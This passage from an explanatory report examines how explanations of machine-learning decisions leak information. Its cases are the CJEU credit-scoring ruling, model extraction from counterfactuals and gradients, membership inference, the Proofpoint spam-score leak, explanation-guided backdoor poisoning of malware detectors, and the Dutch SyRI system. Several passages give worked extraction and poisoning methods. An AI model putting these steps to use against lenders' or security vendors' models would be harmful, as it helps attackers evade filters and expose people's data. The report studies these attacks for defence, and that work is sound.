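An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed disclosures that would have given CK the whole model: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have handed over a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check this information.

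The Court of Justice set a different test, which entitles a person to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this test, because most people could not use either to contest a decision. The complexity of the model does not justify explaining less. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that people should be able to understand how the company used their data as well as which data it used.

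A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides whether it can stay secret. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Under the ruling, lenders do not have to send applicants their formula. The judges suggested a counterfactual explanation instead, but this can also reveal the formula. They did not discuss people who collect explanations to copy a model.

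### How one answer gives away a linear model

Suppose a lender uses two features, monthly income in thousands of euros (x₁) and years in the current job (x₂). It multiplies each by a secret weight, adds the results, and approves anyone whose total reaches a secret threshold. It rejects an applicant who earns €2,000 a month and has been in the job for one year, the point (2, 1), and explains that the nearest point it would have approved is (3, 3).

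A straight line separates the applicants this lender approves from those it refuses. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, and in a linear model the weights point in exactly that direction. The step from (2, 1) to (3, 3) is (1, 2), so the weight on years is twice the weight on income. The point (3, 3) lies on the line, and 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. The lender therefore approves anyone for whom

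x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 9.

One answer has exposed the entire model. The lender may have written 10, 20 and 90 instead of 1, 2 and 9, but its decisions would be the same.

With a bare refusal, the applicant would have learned only that (2, 1) falls short, which is true under countless rules. An attacker who receives only yes or no could keep the time in the job at one year and try incomes between €2,000 and €10,000, halving the remaining range each time. After ten answers they would know to within €8 that approval begins at €7,000. Ten more answers at a fixed income of €2,000 would show that approval there begins at 3.5 years. Those two points determine the line, so the attacker needs about twenty applications to approximate what a single counterfactual reveals exactly.

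Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features, if the lender uses a smooth distance measure, such as straight-line distance. The proof also covers logistic regression, which is common in credit scoring and turns a weighted sum into a probability. They point out that banking regulation often favours linear models because people can interpret them, so many lenders probably use the kind of model that is easiest to copy.

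The leak is smaller if the lender measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature. The shortest route to approval then changes only the feature with the largest weight, so the nearest approved point for the applicant at (2, 1) is (2, 3.5). This reveals one point on the line but not its slope. A second answer, from (4, 1) to (4, 2.5), would determine the whole line.

| What the lender tells the applicant at (2, 1) | What an attacker learns | Answers needed for the whole rule |
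|---|---|---|
| "Refused" | (2, 1) falls short | About 20, for a close approximation |
| Nearest approved point by straight-line distance: (3, 3) | The whole rule | 1 |
| Nearest approved point by total change: (2, 3.5) | One point on the line | 2 |

For a model with p features, Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 answers of the last kind always suffice, so a scorecard with 20 features could withstand up to 20 of them. This safer form of explanation is also more practical because it is easier to follow: "At your present income, three and a half years in your job would have been enough."

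The proofs assume that the lender always returns the exact nearest point and that every feature can take any value. Real lenders round their figures and use categories such as "employed" and "self-employed", which would make an exact copy harder to obtain.

### Copying more complicated models

A gradient reveals a linear model even more directly than a counterfactual does, because the gradient is the model's list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer of units that switch on and off. Such a network behaves like a linear model, with a constant gradient, until a unit switches and the gradient jumps. The attacker picks two inputs with different gradients, repeatedly halves the interval between them to find a jump, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other.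 The difference gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign, which the attacker can work out from some ordinary outputs.

When explanations reveal gradients, the number of queries needed to reconstruct a network with h hidden units grows roughly as h log h, regardless of how many features the input has. Without gradients, the number of queries must also grow with the number of features.

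In their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method that works on any network. They trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. For a small network that read handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On small colour photographs, the same design took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, so complexity gave some protection. However, these experiments tested image classifiers, and few lenders would provide gradients to applicants.

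In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) tested a case closer to lending. They trained a small neural network on records of 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users to predict who would default. The attacker submitted records from the same population, received a decision and a counterfactual for each, and used both as training data for a copy. After 250 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 98% of new cases. A copy trained on 4,948 decisions without counterfactuals agreed on only 88.5%.

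That comparison probably exaggerates how much the counterfactuals helped. About 78% of the people in this data set did not default, and the copy trained without counterfactuals was 77.9% accurate at predicting actual defaults, so it may have learned little more than to predict that nobody would default. Counterfactuals correct this imbalance automatically because they supply an approved case for every refused one, but a competent attacker could have corrected it without them.

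Knowing what real applicants look like mattered more than knowing how the original network was built, which the attacker did not need. On a separate income data set, 1,000 queries produced roughly 95% agreement when the attacker had realistic records, 93% when they knew only how common each value was, and about 85% when they made records up at random. Giving several varied counterfactuals per query, which offers applicants more options, improved the copies further.

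Decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of thresholds, can be copied exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) does this by repeatedly dividing the range of possible applicants. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least €2,500 and has been in their job for at least two years. The attacker considers incomes up to €8,000 and jobs of up to ten years, and first asks about the midpoint, €4,000 and five years. The lender approves, and its explanation places the nearest refusal at €2,500, so the attacker splits the range there. A second question shows that nobody below €2,500 is approved. A third, above €2,500, places the nearest refusal at two years, so the attacker splits that part again. One question in each of the two remaining parts shows that it has a single outcome, so the attacker has the whole tree after five questions.

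The same method works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Khouna and colleagues attacked forests trained on records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They needed about 130 queries on average to perfectly copy a forest with 100 trees and nearly 7,000 nodes (the points where a tree splits or ends), compared with about 74 for a forest of five trees. Much of a large forest is redundant, so a model too complex for a person to read was not much harder to copy. The researchers also copied single trees trained on two credit data sets.

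The attacker can ask for the nearest case that gets a different decision within any range they choose, which an ordinary applicant cannot do. A website that lets people hold some features fixed while exploring others would come close to allowing this. The COMPAS data also had only five features, and in the worst case the number of queries grows very quickly as features are added.

### What explanations reveal about people

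Copying a model harms the lender first, but explanations can also expose borrowers. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge", reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and describes several that expose borrowers.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) used counterfactuals for membership inference. The records a model trained on tend to lie further from the boundary between approval and refusal than other records do, so a long distance from a person's record to its counterfactual is weak evidence that the record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on applications for credit secured on a home, the best attack ranked a training record above an outside record 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of people outside the training data, the attack identified 5.13% of the people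 in it.

How serious this is depends on the proportion of tested people who are in the data. Among 1,000 people in the data and 1,000 outsiders, the attacker would correctly flag about 51 as being in the data and wrongly flag 10. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are in the data, the attacker would flag about 5 correctly and 99 wrongly. On two other data sets, about income and diabetes, several versions of the attack did little better than guessing.

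Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) showed that attackers can reconstruct a customer's data from a report of Shapley values, the feature attributions that SHAP produces. The attacker submits records of their own to learn how the attributions depend on the data, then obtains another customer's report and uses it to infer that customer's data. Oksuz and colleagues note that the researchers demonstrated the attack on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. The features that mattered most to the model were also the easiest to recover.

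The invented lender shows why this works. Suppose its average applicant is at (4, 3), meaning an income of €4,000 and three years in the job. Calculated in the same way as at the airport gate, the attributions for the applicant at (2, 1) are

income: 1 × (2 − 4) = −2, and years: 2 × (1 − 3) = −4.

An attacker who sees only the report "−2 and −4" can reverse the calculation if they know the weights and averages. The income is 4 − 2 = 2, and the years are 3 − 4/2 = 1. They can work out the weights and averages from the reports on two applications of their own, as long as both features differ between the two. In 2024 Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact Shapley values from a linear model always allow perfect reconstruction of the inputs.

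A lender's explanation of a decision can leak the customer's record in this way even if that record was not in the training data. A report that gives an attribution for income, but not the income itself, can therefore be as sensitive as a payslip.

Leaving a sensitive feature out of a model does not always keep it private. Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained classifiers to guess attributes such as race and sex from a model's explanations. The classifiers succeeded even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them.

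### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues argue that the term "black-box" is too vague to describe an attacker, because a service that keeps its weights secret but returns gradients may reveal nearly as much as if it had published the weights. They classify attacks by how the attacker gets an explanation, and find five routes. In credit scoring, the routes might look like this.

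| Route | Example in lending | What helps to close it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service gives the attacker an explanation | A fraud ring applies for loans and collects the reasons | Less precise explanations, limits tied to real identities | Protecting only the score |
| The attacker works one out | They vary an application, watch the decisions and fit their own model | Limits on decisions and scores as well | Switching explanations off |
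| Another customer's explanation leaks | A thief steals reports from a loan broker | Encryption, access rules, early deletion | Limits on applications |
| The attacker has inside access | An analyst misuses tools for inspecting the training data | Restricting staff and auditor access | Changing what applicants see |
| The lender publishes a general explanation | It releases a simplified copy of its model | Testing the copy for leaks before release | Limits on queries afterwards |

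Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) found that a simplified copy of a model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. A lender cannot retract such a copy after publishing it.

The table also explains why a lender cannot protect itself simply by refusing to explain. An attacker who can send enough applications and see the decisions can construct explanations without help. What matters is how much easier the lender's own explanations make the attack, and Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring this directly:

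extra leakage = success with the explanation − success without it.

The attacker's other knowledge and the number of queries must be the same with and without explanations. Many studies change several things at once. Liu and colleagues (2024), for example, used explanations to decide which parts of an image to disturb, and could then tell training images from others very well. However, their attack also did much better than older ones when they chose the parts without explanations, so the explanations accounted for only part of the improvement. Yan and colleagues (2022) made a cleaner comparison and found that explanations improved a copied model's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 9.25 on small colour photographs.

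An explanation's risk depends on whether it contains the information an attack needs, so no type of explanation is always dangerous. A counterfactual contains a point on the model's decision boundary, which helps an attacker copy the model. Shapley values are more useful to an attacker trying to reconstruct a customer's income.

### Defences and what they cost the applicant

Several obvious defences have failed. Smoothing gradients with SmoothGrad made almost no difference to how much they helped Milli and colleagues copy models. In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, the defenders altered each explanation slightly to mislead an attacker training a copy, but the attacker's accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

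MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds noise to a model's confidence scores but leaves the accompanying explanations unchanged. Attackers who used those explanations could still rank a training record above a non-training record about 87% of the time. A lender that protects its scores this way but releases unprotected explanations therefore gains little protection against membership inference.

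Robust counterfactuals, which lie a little beyond the decision boundary so that small changes do not undo them, also offer limited protection. Otto and colleagues show that they at most double the number of queries needed to copy a linear model. Approximate counterfactuals are not necessarily safer than exact ones. Khouna and colleagues found that older attacks generally worked better with approximate counterfactuals, apparently because they were more varied.

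Query limits work badly against an attack that needs so few queries. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attacker can send all the queries at once or spread them over several accounts, and that the queries resemble those of ordinary users. Lenders are better protected than most online services because loan applicants normally have to prove their identity and document their income. An attacker who needs 250 varied applications would need many real or stolen identities. But this protection disappears if the lender also runs an online eligibility calculator that gives anyone the same explanations for invented figures.

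Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, but only for the training data. It adds enough randomness that no single record can change the result much. If a lender trains its model this way, explanations computed only from that model cannot weaken the guarantee. They can still help someone copy the model or reveal a new applicant's data, because that applicant was never in the training set. The randomness can also move the decision boundary and make counterfactual advice less practical.

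Adding randomness to the explanations themselves has worked in some tests. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) generated counterfactuals with differential privacy, which lowered the success rate of attempts to copy the model towards that of an attacker with no counterfactuals. *DeepLeak* (2026) used clipping, masking and noise to reduce what explanations of image classifiers revealed about training-set membership by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

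An average loss of usefulness can hide a serious loss for one person. Suppose the invented lender adds noise and tells the applicant at (2, 1) to aim for (2.8, 2.8) instead of (3, 3). The applicant spends nearly two years getting there and applies again, but the new score is 2.8 + 2 × 2.8 = 8.4, below the threshold of 9, so the lender refuses them a second time. The lender could avoid this by always overstating the target, for instance as (4, 4), but then it asks for €1,000 more a month and one more year than necessary. Noise also protects less if the attacker can request many explanations of the same case, since averaging them tends to cancel out the errors.

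Deliberately giving an applicant a false target also creates a legal problem, because the lender can hardly claim to have explained the principles it actually applied. Telling the applicant less is easier to defend than telling them something untrue. With the one-feature counterfactual, the lender accurately tells the applicant how much of a change would have been enough and reveals only one point on the model's decision boundary.

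### Whether lenders should use simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in an influential 2019 paper that people should use models simple enough to understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. A separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Rudin also argued that on data with meaningful features, such as credit histories, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

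CK's case shows the danger of an explanation that is separate from the model. She received a good score and a statement about equal weighting, while the phone company received an assessment that led it to refuse her. With a short scorecard, the authority could have recalculated her result by hand and seen the discrepancy at once.

The evidence does not show that a complicated model would protect a lender much better than a simple one. The security objection to simple models is that they are the easiest to copy. One counterfactual can expose a linear model completely, and a few queries can expose a small tree. But a copy of the neural network trained on credit card data reached 98% agreement with the original after 250 queries, and the forest of 100 trees was copied completely after about 130. Both models were also hard for people to understand, so a lender that chose either for secrecy would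 make its own staff's work harder and delay a well-equipped attacker only briefly.

The best evidence that complexity helps protect a model is that the saving is only tenfold on large image networks, compared with a thousandfold on the simplest ones. This matters less for lenders, who rarely need networks that large for a table of incomes and debts.

The objection also assumes that a lender with an interpretable model must show it to everyone. In a later paper on models that are "interpretable but not transparent", Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) keep a simple model private and release explanations chosen to reveal less of its decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues describe the explanations as still faithful, but note that the method protects neither the training data nor applicants' records.

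A lender can use a scorecard that its staff and the authorities can read in full, and send each refused applicant a counterfactual that changes only one feature. Someone who collected enough of these counterfactuals could still reconstruct the scorecard, so the lender also has to check applicants' information against outside records.

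## Email and malware filters: outputs that help attackers

The law requires lenders to explain their refusals, but makers of security products often release similar information by choice, because the people who run a filter need to see why it blocked or passed something. At Proofpoint, which filters other companies' email, some of that information could also reach outsiders.

### Scores in email headers

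Proofpoint's email filter could add scores from its spam model to a message's headers, which are lines of technical data that mail programs normally hide. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could collect these scores to build a copy of the model, then use what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably.

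Researchers built a copy of an email filter's model from emails and the scores attached to them, without needing the model's weights. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, reports that they used the copy to get past the live system. It links the case to *42* (2019), a talk Will Pearce and Nick Landers gave at the DerbyCon security conference on 7 September 2019.

Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The company said the copied score was an interim figure from one spam engine, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam and did not use it at all to detect malware. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that the vast majority of its customers ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the weakness 3.7 out of 10. That rating counts a small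 loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leak but not the malicious email that the leak might help deliver.

The company's best argument is that an attacker who has copied one engine must still get past the second. But this does not help customers who never switched the second engine on. The company's point about interim scores is weaker, because an interim score is useful to an attacker as long as it tends to rise and fall with the final one, and the reported bypass suggests that it did.

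Proofpoint announced no change to the product but recommended that customers configure the filter to reject mail for nonexistent recipients. Otherwise, another mail server might return such mail to its sender with the scores still attached. Customers could also stop adding the header containing the scores. The company said this would not make the product less effective, because customers mainly used the header to see scores in other services.

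### Why a score helps an attacker more than a verdict

A filter might add up points for the words in a message and block any message that scores 60 or more. If a message scores 85 and replacing one word lowers its score to 78, an attacker who sees the scores learns that the replacement saved seven points. An attacker who sees only the verdicts learns that the filter blocked both versions, and can't tell whether the replacement helped.

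A score from 0 to 999 can give an attacker almost ten bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a verdict with two possible values. Every scored message also helps the attacker train a copy of the filter, whereas verdicts reveal little about messages far from the threshold.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested two attacks, one that used the model's scores and one that used only its verdicts. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The figures for the model under attack are averages over ten attack strengths, from no change to a change of 0.3 standard deviations in every feature.

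| What the classifier examines | Accuracy without attack | Attacker sees verdicts | Attacker sees scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 98.1% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| Network traffic | 97.4% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| Traffic from connected devices | 99.8% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| Encrypted traffic | 99.9% | 89.4% | 43.8% |

The attack that used scores also did more damage to random forests than the verdict-only attack on all four data sets, though on phishing links the difference was only about one percentage point. Rajhans and Khawarev did not give the two attacks equal numbers of queries, and they tested the verdict-only attack on fewer examples. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences.

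### Attributions that guided the poisoning of malware detectors

A feature attribution provides more information than a score alone because it shows how much each feature contributed to the score. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that use attributions to choose which features to corrupt in a detector's training data.

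Antivirus companies need millions of example files and get many of them from services that accept files from anyone. Several existing antivirus programs label the submissions, so an attacker cannot simply have malware labelled as harmless. But the attacker can submit harmless files that share an unusual pattern. A model trained on them may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless, and later let through malware that contains it. SHAP attributions have helped researchers find patterns that strongly influence the model.

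| Files | Model | Share of training data poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs (600,000 in training) | Boosted trees | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows programs (600,000 in training) | Neural network | 1% | About 5% |
| PDF files (10,000 in all) | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android apps (about 129,000 in all) | Linear classifier | 2% | 43% |

The last column counts only malware that the model caught before the poisoning, so each figure would be 100% without the poisoning. The boosted trees' accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average, so a company that checked the poisoned model on a normal test set would not have noticed anything wrong.

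The table's results for Windows programs are for an attacker who can set features freely. In practice, most changes would break the program or have side effects, and the researchers' tool could reliably alter only 17 of the 2,351 features. Even when the attacker was limited to those features and calculated attributions only from the model's outputs, poisoning 1% of the data reduced the boosted trees' detection rate to 44.6%.

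In every version of the attack, the researchers calculated the attributions themselves, sometimes from a substitute model instead of the target. With the substitute's attributions and the same 17 features, the average detection rate was about 55% for the boosted trees and 57% for the neural network. Withholding explanations would therefore make this attack slower and somewhat weaker, but would not prevent it.

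Severi and colleagues then tested three ways to remove the poisoned files planted by the attacker limited to 17 features. An isolation forest, which looks for unusual examples, was the most successful. The table compares a conspicuous pattern with one chosen to blend in with harmless files. Each attack used 6,000 poisoned files.

| Model and pattern | Detection after attack | Detection after clean-up | Poisoned files removed | Other harmless files removed |
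|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, conspicuous | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Boosted trees, blended | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, conspicuous | 41.0% | 99.99% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, blended | 84.6% | 80.3% | 175 | 13,289 |

None of the three defences could isolate the blended files. However, blending in made the attack less effective, and more than four fifths of the marked malware was still caught.

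The successful clean-ups also depended on knowing which features mattered, so this knowledge helped the defender as well as the attacker. Severi and colleagues first reduced the data to the 32 most important features. When they ran the same method on all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

### Randomised attributions

Some cloud services return an explanation with every answer, and an attacker can be a customer. *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) considers a malware detector of this kind. An attacker could add up the attributions for many files to find the features that the model most strongly associates with harmless programs, then use those features to poison the training data.

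XRand hides this ranking by shuffling the top of it. It swaps some of the top k features with features from the next τ places. The choice is random but favours swaps that do less damage to the explanation. XRand then adjusts the explanation for each file to fit the new order. A top feature keeps its place with probability

e^β / (e^β + τ − 1).

β depends on the privacy budget ε, which is smaller when the protection is stronger. XRand makes the swaps once and keeps them, so an attacker cannot average them away by asking repeatedly, as they could with fresh noise.

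Nguyen and colleagues tested XRand against Severi's attack with 1% of the training data poisoned. The attack's success rate against boosted trees fell from 77.8% with ordinary SHAP explanations to 10.2% with XRand at ε = 1. Its success rate against a neural network fell to 5.3% with XRand at ε = 10.

They also report that the explanations stayed about as faithful as the originals. To check this, they erased the 20% of features that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's output changed. That is about 470 of the 2,351 features, but XRand, with k = 10 and τ = 50, reorders only the top 60. Most swaps would probably leave the same features among the 470, so this test could easily miss them.

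An analyst who reads only the first ten features might well notice the swaps. If the ten share a total budget of ε = 10 equally and all possible swaps are equally good, the formula gives each feature only about a 5% chance of keeping its place. XRand mainly changes the features that count towards a harmless verdict, so it should distort the reasons for flagging a file less than the reasons for clearing it. Anyone investigating why the detector missed malware would need the original attributions. A company could keep those for its own staff and give customers the randomised version, though this would not stop an attacker who calculates attributions from a substitute model.

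### What analysts need explanations for

Security analysts spend much of their time on false alarms. One intrusion detector in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) catches 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless connections. On a network with a million harmless connections and 100 attacks, it would raise about 11,100 alerts, of which 99 would be real.

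Verdicts alone give an analyst no reason to start with one alert rather than another. Explanations let the analyst group the alerts by cause. If 4,000 of them come from a new backup system that moves large files at night, the analyst can check a few, dismiss the group and ask for a correction to the model.

Explanations can also show that a model has learned the wrong thing. In *Machine learning principles*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to understand a model's behaviour so that they can spot anomalies, predict how it will react to unfamiliar inputs, and decide when to constrain it with external rules. It recommends trying simple, interpretable models first and choosing a neural network only for a good reason.

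Explanations are of little use for any of this if they change with each request. Shreekumar and colleagues ran common explanation methods twice on the same PDF files with different random seeds. On average, only about 12% of LIME's top ten features and 17% of SHAP's appeared in both runs, so two analysts looking at the same alert could receive almost entirely different reasons for it.

### A detector that explains itself

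XSEC, the design that Shreekumar and colleagues propose, produces its explanation as part of its decision. During training it learns ten typical patterns for each category, such as "phishing" and "legitimate". Each pattern has a mask that selects a few features. XSEC measures how closely a new input matches each pattern and decides from those similarities alone.

To explain a decision, it takes the best-matching patterns for the chosen category and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity:

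importance = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + …

Suppose the two best patterns have similarities of 3 and 2. The first uses the length of a web address and the number of links, and the second uses the number of links and the age of the site. Address length then gets an importance of 3, number of links gets 5 (3 + 2), and site age gets 2. The analyst learns which features mattered but not what the model looked for in them, because the patterns are lists of numbers that people can't interpret.

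The method always gives the same explanation for the same input. It explained the whole PDF test set in 3.4 seconds, compared with 194 seconds for LIME and 402 for SHAP. Gradient methods also gave identical explanations each time. The simplest of them took under a second but reflected the model's decisions less faithfully in the researchers' tests.

XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy over five tasks, which Shreekumar and colleagues describe as a minimal compromise. The compromise looks larger when one counts mistakes.

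| Task | XSEC, all errors | Most accurate rival, all errors | XSEC, harmless items flagged | Same rival, harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| Phishing websites | 6.15% | 3.55% | 7.10% | 3.10% |
| Network intrusion | 0.85% | 0.53% | 1.10% | 0.85% |

When detecting phishing websites, XSEC flagged more than twice as many harmless sites as its rival, so an analyst would get better explanations but also more false alarms.

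Explanations of the intrusion detector's decisions exposed a weak rule. The detector relied heavily on "time to live", a counter that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. In these data, most harmless connections had a minimum value of 31, while attacks often had higher ones. XSEC missed an attack with a value of 31 and flagged a harmless connection with a value of 254. The explanations for both errors listed time to live among the main reasons.

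Time to live depends on the route through the network and the settings of the sending computer, so a detector that relies on it is much like the model that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. An analyst who sees the explanation can ask for a detector that depends less on time to live, but an attacker can use the same explanation to learn which feature to imitate.

On two other examples, XSEC ranked time to live in the top three, while LIME and SHAP ranked it between eighth and 31st. LIME and SHAP were explaining a different model, which may have relied on time to live less, so their lower rankings do not prove that they missed something.

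### Explanations under attack

XSEC gives the same explanation each time for the same input, but an attacker can still change its verdicts by altering the input. On phishing websites, an attack that followed the model's gradients changed 14.7% of verdicts when it could move each feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations, and 52.15% when the limit was 0.3. The same attack changed 38.15% and 84.15% of an earlier pattern-based model's verdicts. However, XSEC did worse than that model against a simpler, one-step attack at the larger limit.

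Shreekumar and colleagues also tried to change the explanation without changing the verdict, which stayed the same in 99.55% of cases. They compared the explanations before and after the attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of importances have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. XSEC's explanations scored 0.754 and LIME's 0.131. Part of LIME's change may have come from its own randomness, since even without an attack only 56% of its top ten features on this data set stayed the same between runs. The researchers did not design an attack specifically for XSEC's explanations, and they say its resistance to one is an open question.

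An attack that fails to change a model's verdicts can still change its explanations. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked XGBoost with a method that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and observing the output. The method works badly on XGBoost because the model's output stays flat and then jumps, so the attack amounts to little more than random noise. On phishing links, it reduced average accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.0%, but it still shifted the SHAP attributions.

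They measured how this shift grew with the strength of the attack. On their index, 0.5 means steady growth, and a value near zero means the weakest attack moved the attributions about as far as the strongest. XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159 on the four data sets, and 0.056 is about the lowest possible with the ten attack strengths they used. Random forests scored between 0.140 and 0.287, but on one data set repeated runs showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of model.

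The index measures how early the attributions move but not how far, so it cannot show how often an analyst would be misled. Rajhans and Khawarev also let the attacks change every feature freely, which can produce network records that no real traffic would create. Still, a developer who tested only whether the verdict changed would have concluded that XGBoost was nearly immune to this attack and missed its effect on the explanations.

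### When secrecy counts as a layer

Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule of computer security, is that only the key should need to stay secret. In the 1970s, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their list of design principles as "open design", and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2020) applied their list to machine learning.

The NCSC seems to advise the opposite. Since its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), it has told developers to "minimise an adversary's knowledge". Attackers often begin by gathering information, and a company that announces which public model it started from gives them a model to practise on. The NCSC cites the Proofpoint case as an example of what attackers can do with available information. It recommends matching the detail of a model's output to the user's role, so that an engineer might see exact values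 while a less trusted user sees a summary or rounded figures, or is allowed fewer queries.

The two rules are compatible when they govern different decisions. Kerckhoffs's principle covers what a designer may assume when judging whether a system is safe, while the NCSC's advice covers what to publish afterwards. A company can have testers attack its filter with full knowledge of the design, fix the flaws they find, and still keep the scores out of its email headers. The NCSC also warns that some attacks need only the model's final answer, and it urges companies to be transparent about security in general, so it does not recommend relying on secrecy alone.

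The conflict begins when the filter fails that test, as learned models often do, and the company releases it anyway because nothing better exists. The filter's security then depends partly on secrecy, but a model has no key that the company could simply change after a leak.

Severi's experiments give some idea of how much secrecy helps. Hiding the model's internals, so that the attacker had to work out attributions from its answers, made the poisoning only slightly less effective. Limiting an otherwise unrestricted attacker to a fifth of the training data made a difference of about four percentage points. An attacker who lacked the target model, had a fifth of the data and could alter only 17 features did much less damage, reducing detection by about 11 points with 1% of the data poisoned and by about 40 points with 4%. Secrecy does not account for all of this difference, because this attacker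 also used the blended pattern, which was already weaker.

Some defences have something like a key. Proofpoint's newer engine scores mail differently for each recipient and keeps changing, so a copy of the engine built from one person's scores should go out of date and work less well for other people. This is still only loosely like a key, because spam that fools one version may fool the next. Random checks are more like a key. If an airport announces that its gate sends one traveller in fifty to an officer at random, an impostor still cannot tell whether they will be chosen. Each traveller's selection is a new secret, so learning earlier ones does not help.

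XRand's shuffle is harder to replace. If the company drew a new shuffle every week, an attacker could compare the results from different weeks and recover the original ranking. The company therefore has to keep the first shuffle, and an attacker who works it out has permanently defeated the protection.

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a weakness. Proofpoint published its advice about the headers after outside researchers had copied the model and a public database had listed the flaw. A company can hide scores from email senders but share the scores with independent testers who agree to keep them confidential. It can then learn what the scores reveal without waiting for researchers to present their findings at a conference.

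## SyRI: a Dutch fraud-detection system kept secret to prevent gaming

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It defended the system's secrecy by arguing that people who knew what SyRI looked for could adjust their conduct. This is known as gaming, which means changing one's data or behaviour to get a better decision without changing what the system is meant to measure. A government that searches its citizens' records for fraud has to justify such secrecy under human rights law, whereas a company that sells an email filter can largely decide for itself how much to reveal. On 5 February, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life.

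### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies had linked citizens' records for years before SyRI. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situations of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI received its own legal basis in 2014. From 2015, the government launched five projects under the new rules, and it admitted in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

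Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could form a partnership and ask the minister of social affairs to run SyRI on their combined records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance.

A separate body, the Benefits Intelligence Agency, merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the records with a risk model made up of indicators, links between them and a cut-off point. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and rarer indicators added more. If the total reached the cut-off, the agency restored the person's name and sent the data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who checked for mistakes and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued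 a risk report on each of those cases.

A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and no authority could impose a penalty based on one alone. But the report stayed in a register for up to two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell people they were in the register. They could ask, but few would have had a reason to.

The law limited which agencies could take part in SyRI, each agency had to show that its data were necessary, and data on people who were flagged but not reported had to be destroyed within four weeks. Staff had a duty of confidentiality, and the Dutch data protection authority supervised the system in general. These safeguards could limit leaks and misuse, but none let an outsider check whether the risk model was right.

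### The dispute over secrecy

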